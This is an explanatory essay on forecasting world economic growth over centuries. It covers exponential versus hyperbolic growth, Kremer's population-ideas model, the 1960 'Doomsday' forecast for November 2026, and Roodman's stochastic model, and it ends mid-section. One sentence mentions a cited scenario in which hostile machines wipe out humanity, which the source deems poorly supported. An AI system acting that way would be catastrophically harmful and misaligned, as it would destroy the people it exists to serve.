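# Stagnation or Accelerating Growth: Forecasting the World Economy over Centuries

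## What has growth looked like over the last century and the last ten thousand years?

Economic growth is the increase over time in the amount of goods and services that people produce. Most forecasts of it look a year or two ahead, and the ambitious ones a few decades. Forecasts that run for centuries are rarer and less well supported, partly because two long trends in the historical record imply different futures. In the richest countries, income per head has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and most forecasters extend that trend. Over the last ten thousand years, however, the growth rate of the world economy has risen about a hundredfold, and extending that pattern implies growth far faster than any country has known. Several leading theories of growth imply a third outcome, in which growth fades away as the world's population stops growing. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI)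 is the most discussed reason why growth might speed up again.

### Output, income and growth rates

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the goods and services a country produces in a year, and gross world product (GWP) is the same total for the whole world. GDP per head, also called income per head, is GDP divided by population and is the usual rough measure of living standards. Frontier income is GDP per head in the technologically leading economies, and researchers usually use the United States to represent them. Poorer countries can grow quickly for a while by adopting machines and methods that already exist elsewhere. The leaders have nobody to copy, so their growth better measures how fast new technology makes people richer.

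Totals in current dollars mislead because they change with prices and exchange rates as well as output. In the April tables of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), world output rises nearly 7%, from about $118 trillion in 2025 to $126 trillion in 2026, but real growth, meaning growth after inflation, is only 2.6% for 2026. A dollar also buys more in India than in Switzerland. When the IMF values output at purchasing power parity, which corrects for such price differences, the 2026 total is about $223 trillion. Growth rates from here on are real.

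A growth rate is easier to picture as a doubling time. Something that grows by g percent a year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g/100) years, which is close to 70/g for small rates. Income that grows by 2% a year doubles in 35 years. At 3% it takes about 23 years, and at 0.03% about 2,300, which is longer than the time since Augustus. The approximation gets worse as rates rise. At 30% a year, 70/g gives 2.3 years, but the true doubling time is 2.6. The growth rate of total output is roughly the growth rate of output per head plus the growth rate of population.

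Economists usually plot long-run growth on a logarithmic (or ratio) scale, where equal vertical distances represent equal multiples rather than equal amounts. For example, *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones 2023) plots US income per person with evenly spaced marks at $4,000, $8,000, $16,000, $32,000 and $64,000. Income that grows at a constant percentage rate takes the same number of years to double each time, so its path is a straight line. A steeper line means faster growth. If the line bends upward, the growth rate is rising, and if it flattens, the rate is falling.

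Exponential and super-exponential growth are easy to confuse on an ordinary chart, where even exponential growth, with its fixed doubling time, looks like a long flat stretch followed by a take-off. Under super-exponential growth, the percentage growth rate itself rises, so each doubling tends to come sooner than the one before, and the path curves upward even on a logarithmic chart.

### The steady century and the accelerating millennia

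On Jones's chart, a straight line with a slope of 2% a year fits US income closely. Income doubles about every 35 years at that rate, so the four doublings from $4,000 to $64,000 take 140 years, roughly the span of the chart. Growth was faster than 2% in some decades and slower in others, but income kept returning to the line. Wynne and Derr find that output per person grew about 1.9% a year from 1870 to 2024 in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. The average rate stayed about the same through two world wars, the Great Depression and the financial crisis of 2007–09. It also stayed about the same through the arrival of electrification, the internal combustion engine and the computer, each of which looked at least as important in its day as AI does now. At 1.9% a year, output per American rose roughly eighteenfold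 over the 154 years.

Growth looks quite different over the last ten thousand years. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), assembles a series for GWP that starts in 10,000 BCE. The ancient figures are rough estimates. The first, $1.6 billion, is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year, in 1990 dollars. The series reaches $741 billion by 1820 and about $74 trillion by 2019.

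Between 10,000 BCE and 1820, output doubled almost nine times, and an average doubling took about 1,300 years. From 1820 to 2019, it doubled between six and seven more times, about once every 30 years. The latest doubling in the series took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

Tom Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, also for Open Philanthropy, describes the same history in terms of growth rates. GWP growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% a year to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Naively extrapolating this pattern would put the next tenfold rise, from 3% to 30%, within a few decades.

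A constant growth rate doesn't fit this history. Using a separate set of estimates by the economist Bradford DeLong, the research group AI Impacts found in *Historical economic growth trends* that each time the world economy doubled in size, the absolute amount it grew per year rose by a factor of roughly 2.8 to 3.4. At a constant growth rate, that factor would be exactly 2.

Both records can be right partly because they measure different things. As Roodman notes, most people lived barely above subsistence before 1800, so a growing world economy mostly meant more people rather than richer ones. But Davidson finds that income per head in the United States, England and France also grew super-exponentially over the longer run.

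The records also overlap only briefly, and they roughly agree where they do. AI Impacts found that twentieth-century growth fell far below the accelerating trend, and that growth slowed over the last fifty years of its data. The century of steady growth is thus the most recent part of the long record, and it follows a long period of acceleration. The usual explanation for the levelling off starts with falling birth rates. Forecasters disagree about whether the levelling off is permanent. AI Impacts thought it unclear which trend deserves more weight. Based on the two trends alone, Davidson would favor the steady one for the near future, because its data are newer and better, and would give the accelerating one more weight as the horizon lengthens.

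### Steady growth, stagnation and explosive growth

Steady growth means that frontier income keeps rising by about 2% a year. This is exponential growth, which appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart. World output would grow slightly faster while population rises and poorer countries catch up. Davidson's "standard story" is broader, covering forecasts from a marked slowdown to growth rising to 4% a year.

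In the stagnation scenario, growth in income per head falls to near zero and stays there, so the line on a logarithmic chart nearly flattens. People and their grandchildren would have roughly the same living standard. Total output could still change. For example, it would fall if the population shrank while income per head stayed constant.

Davidson defines explosive growth as GWP growth above 30% a year, about ten times today's rate. At that pace, the world economy would double in less than three years. Explosive growth differs from super-exponential growth, which means that the growth rate itself is rising, whatever its level. An economy that jumped to 30% growth and stayed there would trace a steep straight line on the logarithmic chart, so its growth would not be super-exponential. If growth instead rose gradually from 2% to 4% over a century, it would be super-exponential but far below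 the explosive threshold.

The curve most often associated with this scenario is the hyperbola, which gets steeper even on a logarithmic chart. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes how the curve rises past every finite level before a fixed date, its vertical asymptote. No real economy can do this, so a hyperbola can at best describe a limited period of history, before growth departs from the curve.

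Other outcomes are possible besides these three. Growth of 8% or 10% a year at the frontier would transform the world without meeting Davidson's threshold. Wynne and Derr sketch paths for US income to 2050, including one in which hostile machines wipe out humanity and another in which machines learn to make everything and scarcity ends. They see little empirical evidence for putting much weight on either.

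### What compounding does over 300 years

The table gives the number by which income multiplies if it grows at a constant rate.

| Growth per year | After 10 years | After 100 years | After 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.02 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 1.10 | 2.7 | 20 |
| 2% | 1.22 | 7.2 | 380 |
| 3% | 1.34 | 19 | 7,100 |

If income per head in a country is $80,000, 300 years of growth at 0.2% a year would raise it to about $146,000, which some rich places are already close to. At 1% it would reach $1.6 million. At 2%, which sounds cautious, the average person would have about $30 million a year in today's money, and at 3% close to $570 million. It is hard to say what such sums would buy, so assuming that growth will continue at the same rate is very strange in a forecast for 2325, though modest in one for 2035.

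The reason is that growth compounds. If two economies start level and grow at rates g₁ and g₂ (written as fractions, so that 2% is 0.02), then after t years the ratio between them is close to e^((g₁ − g₂)t), which depends only on the gap in rates multiplied by the number of years. A gap of one percentage point held for ten years makes the faster economy about 10% larger, a difference that a deep recession or a run of good years can hide. Over 300 years the same gap makes it nearly twenty times larger. Between the top and bottom rows of the table, the difference is about a third after a decade and a factor of almost 4,000 after three centuries.

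In Wynne and Derr's preferred scenario, AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for ten years. They estimate that this would raise US income per head in 2050 by only a few thousand dollars, "not trivial but not earth shattering either". Income would be about 3% higher than without the boost. If the extra 0.3 points lasted for 300 years, income would end up about 2.4 times higher.

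A finance ministry planning for the next decade loses little by assuming 2% annual growth if the actual rate is 1% or 3%. But if explosive growth began soon, a ten-year plan based on the old trend would be badly wrong, because output growing at 30% a year multiplies almost fourteenfold in ten years. In a forecast over centuries, the choice of trend determines nearly everything else.

### Growth in 2025 and 2026

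World growth is now close to 3% a year, the latest rate in the long-run record. The IMF's October forecasts put it at 3.1% in 2026, after 3.5% in 2025, and at 3.4% in 2027 (Kurtenbach, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026). The dip reflects a war-driven rise of about 41% in oil prices, though the boom in AI investment has partly offset the effect on growth. US growth is 2.3% in each of the three years, according to Gulf News' *World economy near its breaking point, IMF cautions* (2026). These rates are for total output, so growth per head is lower wherever population is rising. The IMF's headline world figure weights countries by purchasing power, which gives more weight to fast-growing countries such as India, so it is higher than the 2.6% in the April tables, which use market exchange rates.

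The most recent US figure is higher. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), a release from the official US statistics bureau, reports that real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second. An annual rate is what a year's growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted four quarters; the actual rise over the three months was about 1.1%. One quarter this strong is well within the ordinary scatter around a 2% line, and the figure is provisional. The bureau's first estimate for the quarter was 3.4%, so the revision was nearly as large as the gap between the 2% and 3% rows of the table.

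## How can growth keep speeding up, and what became of the first forecast built on it?

Growth can keep speeding up over thousands of years only if a larger economy grows faster than a smaller one. The simplest equation with that property takes a few lines to solve. In 1960 three researchers used it to forecast that the human population would become infinite in November 2026.

### The hyperbolic equation

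Exponential growth follows the equation dy/dt = s·y, where y is the size of the economy, dy/dt is the amount it adds per year and s is a constant. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, which is s however large the economy becomes. Hyperbolic growth differs only in the exponent:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B), with B greater than zero.

Dividing by y now gives a growth rate of s·y^B, which rises with y. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles when the economy doubles in size. If B is 0.5, the economy has to quadruple before its growth rate doubles.

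To solve the equation, put everything that involves y on one side, so that y^−(1+B) dy = s dt. Integrating from today's size, y₀, then gives

y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − s·B·t.

The left side is the inverse of the economy's size, raised to the power B. It falls by the same amount every year, so it eventually reaches zero, and at that moment y is infinite. This point is the singularity. It comes when t = y₀^(−B)/(s·B), and because today's growth rate g equals s·y₀^B, the waiting time is simply

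T = 1/(B·g).

After t years the growth rate is g/(1 − t/T), where g is today's rate and T is the number of years until the formula gives infinite growth. Growth reaches ten times today's rate when a tenth of those T years is left.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, estimates B at 0.55 from GWP figures since 10,000 BCE. If growth is 3% today, the singularity comes after 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years, and growth passes 30% after about 55 years. The table follows this path, using instantaneous growth rates.

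| Years from now | Growth rate | Output (today = 1) | Output at a steady 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 4.5% | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 8.8% | 7.1 | 3.3 |
| 50 | 17% | 24 | 4.5 |
| 54.5 | 30% | 66 | 5.1 |
| 60 | 300% | 4,300 | 6.0 |
| 60.6 | infinite | infinite | 6.2 |

The accelerating path is hard to tell from the steady one for a long time. After 20 years the economy is only 14% larger than it would have been under steady growth, and most of the acceleration comes in the last decade. The date also depends heavily on the starting growth rate. If growth today is 2.5% instead of 3%, the wait is 73 years.

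With B = 1 and initial growth of 3% a year, the singularity comes after about 33 years. Each doubling takes half the remaining time, so the first takes about 17 years, the second 8, and the third 4. Infinitely many doublings fit into the 33 years, so the curve reaches infinity on a finite date.

Both values of B have some support in the historical data. According to *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012), world output from 1 to 1973 CE followed a "quadratic" hyperbola, which corresponds to B = 0.5, close to Roodman's estimate. For population alone, B is near 1.

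If B is negative, the growth rate falls as the economy gets larger. The growth rate stays constant forever only if B is exactly zero. Economists call this a knife-edge condition, because the slightest departure from zero makes growth either explode or die away.

### Why a larger economy might grow faster

The economic case for a positive B starts with ideas. Any number of farmers can use the idea of a plough, though only one at a time can use a particular plough. Economists call ideas non-rival for this reason, and Paul Romer put this property at the center of growth theory in 1990. Michael Kremer applies it to population in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Inventing something takes the same work however many people use it, so if a larger population puts the same share of its effort into research, everyone gets more inventions.

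Non-rivalry leads to increasing returns. Suppose the world doubled its land, workers and machines but learned nothing new. Output should double, since the new half could copy the old half. If technology also doubled, so that the same inputs yielded twice as much, output would quadruple. Nobody can double the land, but if land accounts for a third of production, which Kremer considers a generous figure, doubling everything else, including technology, still multiplies output by 2^(1+2/3), or about 3.2.

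Machines, people and technology are accumulable inputs, meaning that their quantity increases when output increases. If X is the bundle of these inputs, and doubling X more than doubles output, then output can be written as X^(1+B), where B is positive. If society turns a constant share s of its output into more inputs, the result is the hyperbolic equation dX/dt = s·X^(1+B). In the example with fixed land, B is 2/3.

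Treating all inputs as a single bundle is a simplification, because a real economy accumulates each input at its own pace. Roodman finds the simplification tolerable. In a model with several inputs, they all explode at the same moment, and a separate one-variable equation describes each of them well as that moment approaches.

For most of history, population grew roughly in line with output, for the reason Thomas Malthus gave. When people live near subsistence, a better harvest keeps more children alive, and the population grows until income per head is back where it started. Together with non-rivalry, this creates an ideas feedback loop, in which more ideas raise output, more output supports more people, and more people produce more ideas.

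### Kremer's model

Kremer's simple model turns the loop into equations. Let A be the level of technology and p the population, and set the fixed quantity of land equal to 1. Output is

Y = A·p^α,

where α is between 0 and 1. Income per head is then A/p^(1−α), so adding people to the same land makes everyone poorer unless technology improves.

Kremer next assumes that population adjusts immediately until income per head equals some fixed level m, which need not be bare physical subsistence. Solving for population gives

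p = (A/m)^(1/(1−α)).

If α is 2/3, population is proportional to the cube of technology, so it grows three times as fast. In general, population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology.

The remaining assumption is about research. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, regardless of how many other people there are. If h is research productivity per person, technology grows at the rate h·p. Population therefore grows at the rate

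h·p/(1−α).

The growth rate of population is proportional to population, so this is the hyperbolic equation with B = 1.

Kremer compared this prediction with estimates of world population going back a million years. Population growth was about 0.5 percentage points faster for each additional billion people. He also found support in regions that lost contact with one another after the last ice age. Starting from the 3.0 billion people alive in 1960, this relationship implies initial growth of 1.5% a year and an infinite population after about 67 years, in 2027.

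The population that matters in the model is everyone whose ideas can eventually spread to one another, so the model doesn't imply that countries with more people should be richer or more inventive. Kremer points out that Belgium had fewer people than Zaire but could use technology from almost everywhere.

A more general version, which builds on work by the economist Charles Jones, relaxes the research assumption:

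dA/dt = h·p^ψ·A^φ.

The exponent ψ describes how research output changes with the number of people. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and above 1 if a larger population lets them specialize and exchange ideas. The exponent φ describes how existing technology affects further invention. When φ is below 1, each percentage improvement takes more effort than the last. The simple model sets both exponents to 1.

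If population still adjusts in the Malthusian way, the hyperbolic exponent becomes

B = ψ − (1−α)(1−φ),

and growth accelerates whenever this is positive. The condition is easier to meet than one might expect. Suppose φ is 0, so that each person adds a fixed absolute amount to technology and a 1% improvement becomes steadily harder. With ψ = 1 and α = 2/3, B is still 2/3. Ideas get harder to find, but population grows fast enough to more than make up for it. Kremer's own rough calibration gives φ = 0.4 and ψ = 1.2, which brings B back to 1.

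A value of φ above 1 would make technology accelerate even if the population never grew. A φ of about 4 could reproduce the population record without any effect of population on invention. Kremer rejects this explanation because, with φ = 4, the rough doubling of technology after the Second World War would have made it improve eight times as fast, and no speedup close to that occurred.

### When Kremer's model stops accelerating

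The acceleration depends on population keeping pace with technology. In his full model, Kremer drops the assumption that population adjusts immediately. Population growth instead depends on income: as income rises, population growth speeds up in poor societies and slows in rich ones.

At first, population nearly keeps up with technology, and income per head hardly rises. But technology improves faster as population grows, so population has to grow faster too, which happens only if income creeps upward. Once population growth reaches its maximum, technology improves faster than population grows, and income per head rises rapidly. People have fewer children as they get richer, a change known as the demographic transition. The long-run result depends on φ and on how fast population grows at very high incomes.

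| Effect of existing ideas | Population growth at high incomes | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| φ = 1 | stays positive | income growth rises without limit |
| φ = 1 | fades quickly to zero | income grows at a constant rate |
| φ below 1 | settles at a positive rate n | technology grows at the constant rate ψn/(1−φ) |
| φ below 1 | falls to zero | growth fades to zero |
| any value up to 1 | turns negative | population dwindles toward zero |

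The same model can therefore produce explosive growth, steady growth or stagnation after the same history of acceleration, so we can't tell which comes next from a good fit to the last ten thousand years alone.

### The forecast for Friday 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, who worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois, were the first to fit a hyperbola to the human population, and they did so without an economic model. They published their forecast, *Doomsday*, in *Science* on 4 November 1960.

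They argued that communication could make human population growth speed up. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for a limited supply of food, so their numbers level off. People can talk to each other and form coalitions, until humanity as a whole is playing a game against nature. A larger population might then be better at surviving, so its growth rate would rise with its size.

To test this, they collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and discarded any that seemed to be copies of one another. The best-fitting curve was

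N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is population and t is the year. This corresponds to B = 1.01, almost exactly the value that Kremer's simple model later implied. The estimates typically lay about 7% from the curve, and the margin of error on the date was 5.5 years either way. They calculated that Charlemagne, given the population figures of his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years. Elizabeth I could have come within 110 years, and Napoleon within 30.

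The decimal .87 corresponds to mid-November. Yakovenko (2025) writes in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that the exact day, 13 November, was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday.

TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster wanted to show that any population growing at an accelerating rate was heading for trouble, even with unlimited food. He didn't really expect humanity to fill the universe in 66 years. The *Science* paper argued that future generations would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. It called for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population constant. In 1960 that meant cutting the birth rate by about half, and suggested measures included heavy taxes on families with more than two children.

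### How long population followed the curve

The forecast did well for longer than most demographers would have expected. The table compares the curve's mid-year value with actual population, in billions. The actual figures come from Kremer up to 1990, from Yakovenko for 2023, and from Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which uses United Nations projections, for 2026.

| Year | Curve | Actual population |
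|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.81 | 3.02 |
| 1970 | 3.31 | 3.69 |
| 1980 | 4.01 | 4.45 |
| 1990 | 5.10 | 5.33 |
| 2023 | 54 | 8.06 |
| 2026 | 480 | 8.30 |

For three decades, world population stayed above the forecast curve. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists follow-ups including "Is Doomsday on Target?" (*Science*, 1975) and his own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* (2010), the mathematician Brad Willms found that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway between the forecast and the predicted doomsday, but that the curve no longer fitted the data up to 2010. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* dates population's fall below the curve to around 1993, a difference of only a year or so.

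The growth rate fell below the curve's rate much earlier. It peaked at about 2.3% in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026). Kremer's figures imply that population grew by an average of 2.0% a year in the 1960s, compared with 1.6% on the curve. In the 1970s it grew by just under 1.9% a year, compared with just over 1.9% on the curve. Growth then fell further behind, but population had grown so fast in the 1960s that it stayed above the curve for another two decades. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025), which also looks at growth rates rather than levels, dates the change to about six decades ago.

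So anyone who checked only the population in 1987 would have thought the forecast was on course, though the process behind it had changed well before then. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right" (*In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, 2026).

On 13 November 2026, the world's population was about 8.3 billion and growing by 0.83% a year. On the forecast curve, it would have reached 480 billion by July. The United Nations (2024) expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slightly. The program of the Complexity Science Hub's *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference* in Vienna covered both the singularity and the consequences of a shrinking population.

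### A new fit and a new date

Victor Yakovenko, the physicist who organized the conference, had re-examined the forecast in *Physica A* the year before. Using population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023, he plotted the inverse of population, 1/N, against time. When B is 1, 1/N falls along a straight line, as in the solution above, so the plot shows when growth was hyperbolic. Extending the line to zero gives the date of the singularity.

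The line is close to straight from about 1800 to 2000, and it reaches zero in 2030, only a few years after the original date. But Yakovenko finds that this fast hyperbolic phase began only around 1700, not two thousand years ago. Before 3000 BCE, growth was roughly exponential, at less than 0.04% a year. It then accelerated slowly, along a curve that would not have reached infinity until 3130. Around 1693, the number of people added per year roughly quadrupled relative to the earlier trend.

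This weakens the claim about Charlemagne and Elizabeth I. If Yakovenko's fit is right, a forecaster in 1690 with perfect data would have missed the date by about 1,100 years. A separate dispute is whether history contains a break at that point or just a gradual acceleration with noisy data.

Yakovenko attributes the break to fossil fuels, because atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in step with population from 1700 to 2000. The correlation suggests a link, but technology, trade, output and much else also rose over those three centuries.

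After 2000 the data bend away from the line, and Yakovenko replaces the singularity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. This forecast is much weaker than his historical fit. The steep decline comes mostly from his choice of formula, which is borrowed from quantum physics and turns an infinity into a symmetrical peak. By United Nations figures, population had already reached 8.23 billion in 2025 and rose to 8.30 billion in 2026. He fitted World Bank data, which are only slightly lower, and population is still growing by nearly 70 million a year.

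### What a predicted infinity means

A growth model can describe three centuries well and fail in the fourth. Some people reject the hyperbolic model entirely because no real population or economy can follow a hyperbola to its end, but exponential growth has the same defect over longer periods. At 2% a year for 10,000 years, output would multiply by about 10^86, and few would reject an exponential fit to the last 150 years for that reason.

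A singularity is better understood as the date by which the model has to stop applying. Yakovenko argues that for population it should stop earlier. On his curve, the annual growth rate is one divided by the number of years left before the singularity, so population grows by about 0.33% a year when 300 years are left and by 10% a year when ten are left. People take decades to grow up and have children, so the pattern has to break once the time left is comparable to a human lifetime.

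*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion through algebra. It derives the 1960 hyperbola as an approximation to a more general growth equation. The approximation holds only while the feedback from population to growth is weak, so it fails near the singularity, where the feedback is strong.

Growth can also speed up indefinitely without ending in a singularity, where it would reach infinity on a particular date. Roodman describes one such model by the demographer Ronald Lee, which was an important influence on Kremer's. The singularity comes from the particular form of the equation, and growth can still accelerate under a different form.

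The objection also doesn't fit how the 1960 forecast failed. Population fell below the forecast curve while it was growing by about 2% a year, half a century before the singularity predicted for the 2020s. The feedback loop broke because people no longer had more children as they got richer, not because population had reached a physical limit. A forecast of output that relies on the same loop needs a reason to expect that extra output will again produce more of whatever generates ideas.

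If the loop keeps running, the equation doesn't show what happens at the end. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, fitted accelerating curves to population and economic data and dated the singularity to 2052, give or take ten years. They interpreted it as a transition to a new kind of behavior, which may already have begun. In the two versions Roodman considers, output might rise enormously without becoming infinite, most plausibly because of AI, or the economy might collapse because its growth has destroyed something it depends on, such as natural resources. Output growth could also just slow down, as population growth has since the 1960s.

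## Did growth before 1900 accelerate smoothly or in a few jumps?

Both sides of this dispute agree that world output grew faster after people took up farming, and far faster again after the industrial revolution, but they disagree about the several thousand years in between. If the ideas feedback loop was at work all along, growth should have sped up gradually as the population rose, and the industrial revolution continued that acceleration. The other view is that growth stayed slow and uneven until something changed in a few countries after 1500. Forecasters can extrapolate from a ten-thousand-year pattern if the first view is right, but have only two or three events to go on if the second is.

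### How economists estimate ancient output

Nobody recorded world output in 5000 BCE, so Roodman estimates it by multiplying a guess at population by a guess at average income. Most of his early population figures come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. The incomes come from the economic historian Angus Maddison, who put the world average at $467 in 1 CE, $453 in 1000 and $566 in 1500, in 1990 dollars. The $400 that Roodman assumes for 10,000 BCE is also Maddison's.

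For the years in between, he assumes that income rose and fell with population. This assumption is sometimes wrong. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's people, and historians think the survivors became richer, but in Roodman's series average world income falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400. But the errors are small compared with the changes in population. Between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, population rose more than fortyfold while assumed income rose by 17%, so nearly all the information about early growth comes from the population figures.

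McEvedy and Jones had some evidence, such as Roman and Chinese censuses and the population densities that different kinds of farming can support. Roodman quotes their assurance that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Published estimates for the same date rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate, because demographers have spent decades copying and adjusting one another's figures. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE back to "a single speculative paragraph" in a much older book.

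Roodman takes his error ranges from HYDE, a historical database that climate modelers use. They are ±100% for 10,000 BCE, ±75% for 1 CE, ±25% for 1700, ±5% for 1900 and ±1% for 2000. The compilers don't say how likely these ranges are to contain the true figure, so they are best treated as rough indicators.

Errors of this size matter because a growth rate depends on two estimates, and a mistake in one can reverse a trend. Kremer's table has 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in 1 CE and 425 million in 1500. These figures imply growth of 0.037% a year before 1 CE and 0.061% after, which looks like acceleration. If there were 255 million people in 1 CE, which is well within the range, growth slowed from 0.042% to 0.034%. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who defends smooth acceleration in the discussion under Garfinkel's essay, accepted that an error like this could easily have happened.

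Kremer points out that estimates of early growth rates could be wrong by a large proportion and the true rates would still be tiny. By his figures, population grew by less than 0.00073% a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BCE, about a fiftieth of the rate over the next ten thousand years. No plausible error could close that gap. The data can therefore show that farming societies grew faster than foragers and industrial societies faster still, but they are much too poor to show whether growth rose steadily between about 5000 BCE and 1500.

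### Roodman's random-growth model

Roodman wrote his statistical study in 2020, using data through 2019, and posted it as a preprint in May 2026. Earlier researchers mostly drew a curve through the data and treated the gaps between the two as errors. Roodman instead puts randomness into the growth process. In his model, growth equals s·y^B, as in the hyperbolic equation, plus a constant for wear and loss and a random shock at every moment. A plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, because a smaller economy has fewer resources to invest in new ideas.

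The model can then simulate history thousands of times from the same starting point. Some simulated economies that start in 10,000 BCE take off by 3000 BCE, while others still haven't by 5000 CE. So a smooth law of this kind doesn't imply that the industrial revolution had to happen around 1800.

Roodman's preferred estimate of B, 0.55, has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error in the estimate) of 0.05, so constant growth is eleven standard errors away. In simulations that start from output in 2019, output reaches infinity by 2047 half of the time, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10^69. That last figure holds only if the model is exactly right, so we can infer very little from it about the real world.

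The date changes only slightly when he changes the data. If he starts the series a million years ago, the median date is 2060 using annual data after 1950 and 2041 using one figure per decade. He prefers figures a decade apart because annual data include booms and slumps that soon reverse, which lowers the estimate of B. He also tried raising or lowering all the old figures together, adjusting older figures more. Dividing the earliest by 2.7 gives B = 0.49 and a median date of 2050, and multiplying them by 2.7 gives B = 0.62 and a median date of 2043.

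Roodman's median explosion date of 2047 is 28 years after 2019, whereas the same B gives a 61-year wait when growth starts at 3%. The wait is shorter because Roodman's projection starts from the level of output in 2019 but takes its growth rate from the fitted curve. Leaving randomness aside, an explosion 28 years away requires initial growth of about 1/(0.55 × 28), or 6.5% a year, which is nearly twice the 3.7% that growth had actually averaged since 2000.

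The date has also moved later as data were added. When Roodman ends the same series in 2000, the median is 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data makes it 2047.

Fitting the model to population alone moves the median explosion year to 2175, with a standard error of 48 years, presumably because birth rates have fallen worldwide. The model fails for income per head. Its median simulated history explodes by 6600 BCE, both for the world and for France, which Roodman uses to represent the technological frontier. He expected a poor fit because societies invest output, not output per head.

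The model's more telling failures are in the preferred series. Roodman fitted the model to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. He repeated the test for later dates, each time using all the earlier data, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile. Since 1960, growth has been slower than the model predicts. If the model were right, high and low results would be scattered at random. A run of high results followed by a run of low ones suggests that the industrial revolution broke with the earlier pattern and that something has held growth back since.

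His estimate of B can't show whether the acceleration was smooth. Garfinkel gives the example of a world with no growth before 1700 and steady growth of 2% a year afterwards. Fitting the equation to that history would give a B well above zero, even though growth changed only once. A positive B shows only that growth rose over the full period, which was not in dispute.

### Five regions cut off by the sea

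Kremer also has evidence that doesn't depend on ancient growth rates. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island nearby. People in each region then had to rely almost entirely on their own inventions until European ships arrived.

If more people produce more ideas, the regions with the most people should have pulled ahead. Nobody knows their populations in 10,000 BCE, so Kremer uses land area instead, assuming that population density was the same everywhere at first.

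| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 (millions) | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 |

Technology in 1500 followed the same order. The Old World led, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians did too, but without boomerangs, spear-throwers, stone tools with handles or a way of making fire. They had also lost their ancestors' ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

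If technology had nothing to do with initial population, the chance of getting this order would be 1 in 120, or 1 in 24 without Flinders Island. That is decent evidence against coincidence, but it doesn't show that population was the cause. A bigger landmass also has more climates and more wild species to domesticate. The two smallest societies were also extremely isolated, and Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* puts more emphasis on isolation as the reason technology developed slowly there. Five cases are too few to separate these explanations.

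Kremer's equation fits the order of the densities better than the sizes of the gaps between them. It reaches the Old World's density by 1500 only if population affects growth almost seven times more strongly than he finds in the long-run world data. Even then, it predicts 0.056 people per square kilometer in the Americas, while he estimates the actual density at 0.36.

A test with more cases than Kremer's found a similar result. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* compares Pacific islands around the time of early European contact and finds simpler tools on islands with fewer people. Two earlier studies of continental populations found no such link, but they lacked data on how much contact each group had with its neighbors.

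This makes it fairly plausible that population mattered for invention, but it doesn't favor smooth acceleration over jumps. If each person has a small chance of making the discovery that starts a new era, a larger population will also tend to reach that era first.

### Hanson's growth modes

The best-known model of jumps is by the economist Robin Hanson. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) describes two million years of world output as a few periods of constant exponential growth, called modes, each much faster than the last. A new mode starts as a small, fast-growing part of the old economy and barely affects the total until it is large.

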